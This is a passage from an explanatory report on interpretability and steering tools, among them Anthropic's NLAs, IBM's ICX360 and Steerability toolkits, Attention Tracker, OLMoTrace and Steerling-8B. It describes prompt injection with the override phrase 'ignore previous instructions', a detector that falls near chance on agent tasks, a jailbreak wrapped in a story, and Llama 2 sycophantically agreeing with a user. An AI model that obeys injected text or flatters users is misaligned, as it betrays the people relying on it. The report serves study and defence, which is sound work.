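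Anthropic released its training code and several trained NLAs for open-weight models, which people can try on Neuronpedia. A comment in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Bazzani and Mossing have also published their code. Outsiders can use these releases to study the method, but not to check the results on Claude.

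### Does this count as a model explaining itself?

Anthropic describes the core idea as training Claude "to explain its own activations", which is true only loosely, because the verbalizer writes the description rather than the target model. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, but training changes it, and it reads a single activation without the surrounding conversation. In Li's terms, the method is closer to extrospection than introspection. Šekrst and Geld call the result "a first-person presentation of a third-person interpretation".

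If researchers ask Claude whether it suspected a test, the question may lead it to reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a separate verbalizer has less opportunity to do this because it sees only one activation. Because the verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation as fully as possible, it may also reveal something that a deceptive model would deny. But they acknowledge that the verbalizer is itself a language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

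Starting from a copy probably makes the verbalizer easier to train, as it did for Li and colleagues' explainers, but that alone doesn't show the verbalizer has privileged access.

NLAs show what an activation represents at one point, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses. When Claude adds 36 and 59, an NLA might show that an activation represents 95, but it probably wouldn't show the two parallel paths that led to the answer.

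## IBM's toolkits and other open-source tools

IBM has released free software for finding which part of a prompt caused an answer by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. This is simpler than using a natural language autoencoder, which can put an activation into words but rarely shows which part of the prompt caused the answer. IBM has also released tools for steering models and for spotting attacks on them. All of these tools examine or alter a model from outside rather than making it describe itself.

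### Which part of the prompt mattered

In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360) is a toolkit for the Python programming language. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, describe its three methods:

- *MExGen* removes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures how much the output changes. It can start with whole sentences and then split the important ones into phrases or words, which means running the model fewer times.
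- *CELL* looks for a small edit to the prompt that leads to a different kind of answer. When asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, a model answered "Airline". After CELL changed "way" to "price", the model answered "$1,099".
- *Token Highlighter* calculates how strongly each token pushes the model towards a chosen reply, such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this". In one example, a request for ways to cause physical harm came wrapped in a story about a warrior training recruits. The sentence with the request got the highest score.

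Li's doctor could use the idea behind MExGen to find out why a model suggested acid reflux. She would remove one sentence of her notes at a time and record how likely the model was to give the same diagnosis. The score for sentence $i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the original diagnosis, $x$ is the full set of notes, and $x_{-i}$ is the notes without that sentence. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

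| Sentence removed | Probability of "acid reflux" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| "I wondered whether it might be reflux." | 12% | 1.61 |
| "The pain gets worse after heavy meals." | 40% | 0.41 |
| "He has smoked for twenty years." | 63% | −0.05 |
| "It also comes on when he climbs stairs." | 72% | −0.18 |

The doctor's remark had by far the largest effect. Sentences with negative scores made reflux less likely. If the model's owner hides the probabilities, MExGen can instead compare the wording of the new output with that of the original.

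Removing one sentence at a time can make important sentences look unimportant. If two sentences both suggest reflux, removing either one may change the output very little. MExGen reduces this problem by adapting LIME and SHAP, two older techniques that remove parts of the input in various combinations.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on summarization and question answering, MExGen's explanations were more faithful than the alternatives, including models' self-explanations. MExGen's inventors ran these tests, but Hong and Roth independently found much the same when they compared a sentence-removal technique with models' self-explanations.

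"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here, though. ICX360's own check alters the parts of the prompt in order of their scores and measures the effect on the output. This is a fair test of whether the output depended on a sentence, but like the prediction test for self-explanations, it can't show how the model used that sentence.

The scores also cover only what is in the prompt. In IBM's example for MExGen, a model summarises a news report about a human skull found near Telford. The summary places the discovery in Shropshire, which the report doesn't mention. The model probably learned in training that Telford is in Shropshire, and MExGen could at most highlight "Telford".

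### How IBM describes the difference

Wei and colleagues write that explanations of this kind "involve a mechanism separate from the LLM". The model answers altered prompts but is never asked for its reasons, so it cannot fabricate them.

IBM researcher Kush Varshney, who argued that explanations make a system easier to audit, is wary of asking a model to explain itself. He told Brodsky that a model might generate a reason that fits its output without having access to the actual cause, and called this "an illusion of understanding". He regards Anthropic's injection experiments as a form of interpretability and warns against equating them with introspection.

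IBM describes its toolkits less carefully in its publicity. IBM Research's *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path* claims that ICX360 helps to expose the "thinking" behind outputs, which overstates what a list of influential sentences shows. Brodsky also writes that IBM built governance layers into its toolkits to keep diagnosis separate from decisions, but neither toolkit's paper describes such a layer, and nothing stops a user from treating a high score as a complete explanation.

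### Changing behaviour with AI Steerability 360

IBM's second toolkit is for changing what a model does. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, sort the available methods by where they act:

- the prompt, for instance by adding examples of good answers
- the model's weights, by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model
- the activations, by steering
- decoding, the stage at which the model chooses each token of its output

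A user can combine several methods and compare the results on the same task. One decoding method edits a model's reasoning trace while the model is generating it.

In the paper's main example, a user introduces herself as a renowned researcher, gives her opinion on a question about language technology, and asks Llama 2 whether it agrees. The model cites her profile and agrees. The researchers compute the difference between the model's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and subtract a multiple of it from the activations at layer 15. After this change, the model replies that it has no personal opinions and that the field has reached no consensus.

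This is some evidence that the user's opinion had swayed the first answer, but removing the opinion from the prompt would give stronger evidence, because the subtraction may only have made the model reluctant to take any position. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that steering often has unintended effects on a model's behaviour. When they steered a small Qwen model to pay more attention to its instructions, moderate steering helped it follow them, but stronger steering made it worse at following them and lowered the quality of its answers.

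There is little public evidence of how many people use either toolkit. IBM Research announced AI Steerability 360 on 15 October 2025, and Miehling and Wei offered a hands-on session, *Learning to Steer LLMs with AI Steerability 360 and In-Context Explainability 360*, at the NeurIPS conference that December. On the code page for In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360), IBM asks people to form a community around the toolkit. In May 2026 the Python Package Index still offered version 0.1.0 of ICX360, a number that developers usually give to an early release.

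An older IBM toolkit, created in 2019 to explain earlier kinds of machine learning, has a better record. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the independent LF AI & Data Foundation adopted it.

### Watching attention for signs of an attack

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides an instruction in text a model should treat only as data. An email that the model is summarising might contain the words "ignore previous instructions", followed by an order to do something else. The hidden instruction acts as a hint that the model may obey without telling the user.

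Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked for signs of such attacks in a model's attention heads, each of which divides its attention among the tokens of the prompt. The researchers, from IBM and National Taiwan University, found that during an attack some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Their detector works in three steps:

1. It runs the model on 30 random sentences, with and without a simple attack added to the end. It keeps the heads whose attention to the instruction falls by a clear margin, which in Llama 3 8B were about 0.3% of all heads.
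2. For a new prompt, it measures how much attention these heads pay to the instruction just before the model starts its reply.
3. It averages these amounts into a *focus score* and flags the prompt if the score is too low:

$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} A_h$$

Here $H$ is the set of selected heads and $A_h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the instruction.

The researchers tested the detector on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how often it rated an attack as more suspicious than a harmless prompt. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts.

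Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, got an average of 0.97 on one of the same collections. Their average fell to 0.57, close to guessing, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools to carry out tasks and the attacks sit inside long tool outputs, such as bank records. The exact figure is uncertain because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples. The security company HiddenLayer sponsored their work.

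Their analysis suggests why the method failed. In a small Qwen model, about 42% of attention heads attended more to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads, whereas Kawasaki and Lee's alternative gives every head its own weight. The alternative scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but at most 0.65 after training on other data. The signs of an attack therefore seem to differ between short prompts and agent tasks.

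Even when the detector works, a low focus score indicates only that something drew the model's attention away from its instruction. The user still has to find out what the model did as a result. The detector also requires attention scores, which usually only the developer can access for a closed model.

### Looking up features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin created in 2023, gives access to the internals of open models. Visitors can look up features, read machine-written descriptions of them, and steer a model interactively. Miehling and colleagues include this steering function in their list of existing steering tools.

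Li and colleagues took their training descriptions from Neuronpedia, and Anthropic put its released natural language autoencoders there for people to try.

When Li's team reviewed the cases where their explainer disagreed most with Neuronpedia, they often blamed Neuronpedia's description. Visitors therefore can't assume that any particular description is right. Steering provides a partial check. If a feature is correctly described as representing comparisons, amplifying it should make the model write more of them.

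Even from an accurate description, Li's doctor might learn that a feature for digestive illness was active but not whether her remark or the patient's symptoms activated it.

### Matching an answer to training text

Someone who wanted to know where "Shropshire" came from would have to search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces a model's output back through trillions of tokens of training text. The work came mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle that publishes the training data for its OLMo models. Makers of open-weight models often release the parameters but keep the data private, which rules out such a search.

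OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share.

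The same weakness should affect any idea that a model paraphrases. A match doesn't prove influence either, because the model might have produced a common phrase without that document.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision, the part a user would most want to trace. This may be partly because the decision is much shorter than the reasoning.

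Lindsey and colleagues think Claude explains addition by imitating explanations in its training text. With an OLMo model, an outsider could search its training text for the passages that such an explanation imitates. Finding one would show where the wording came from, but not how the model added the numbers.

### A model built from named concepts

Neuronpedia labels features after a model has finished training, while the company Guide Labs tried to make the labels part of the model. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it introduced an open model with 8 billion parameters and claimed that the model can trace any token it writes back to the prompt, concepts that people can understand, and its training data.

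Guide Labs argues for this design on the grounds that ordinary models are too tangled to label well after training. Its paper *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* samples random directions in the activations of three open-weight models and lists the words that each direction promotes, and the lists have no clear pattern. Steerling's training instead forces its activations into separate concepts, which the model uses to compute its output. Guide Labs says the calculation also includes a small correction term, so the concepts don't fully account for the output.

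Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows how an auditor might use this. When a prompt leads the model to write instructions for an explosive device, the company identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them, which steers the model away from the harmful answer without retraining.

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. Similarly, grading reasoning traces during training can improve the traces people inspect without improving the model's underlying behaviour.

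The suppression experiment is a partial answer to the objection, because changing a concept changes the output. But if the post's interpretation of the design is right, the concepts come at the end of the calculation, just before the model produces its words. Earlier layers could reach a decision in some other way and activate the appropriate concepts afterwards. If Steerling completed the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its concepts might include Austin but omit the intermediate step through Texas.

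Guide Labs says the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, so the design may not reduce its ability much. Most of the published evidence comes from the company. Outsiders can download the model and try the suppression experiment, but Guide Labs did not include the training code, so they can't repeat the training to find out how much the labels depend on it.

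### What outsiders can check

In their follow-up to Attention Tracker, Kawasaki and Lee dispute the claim that the detector works on any kind of data. Because the code was public, they also found two problems that readers of the original paper alone could not have found. The code calculates the focus score differently from the published formula, and a bug, which they fixed, had put the boundary between instruction and data in the wrong place for some models.

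Outside researchers have made similar discoveries about other methods by training a natural language autoencoder on false summaries, trying to repeat concept injection on open models, and rerunning the hint test on DeepSeek's published traces. In each case they could change the conditions of the experiment, which a reader of a company's report cannot do.

Closed models allow much less of this, but MExGen and CELL need only the text a model produces, so they could in principle test a commercial chatbot. If the chatbot says that it diagnosed reflux because of the patient's symptoms, a user can remove the doctor's remark from the prompt and ask again. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the user would have to run each version several times before trusting a small difference.
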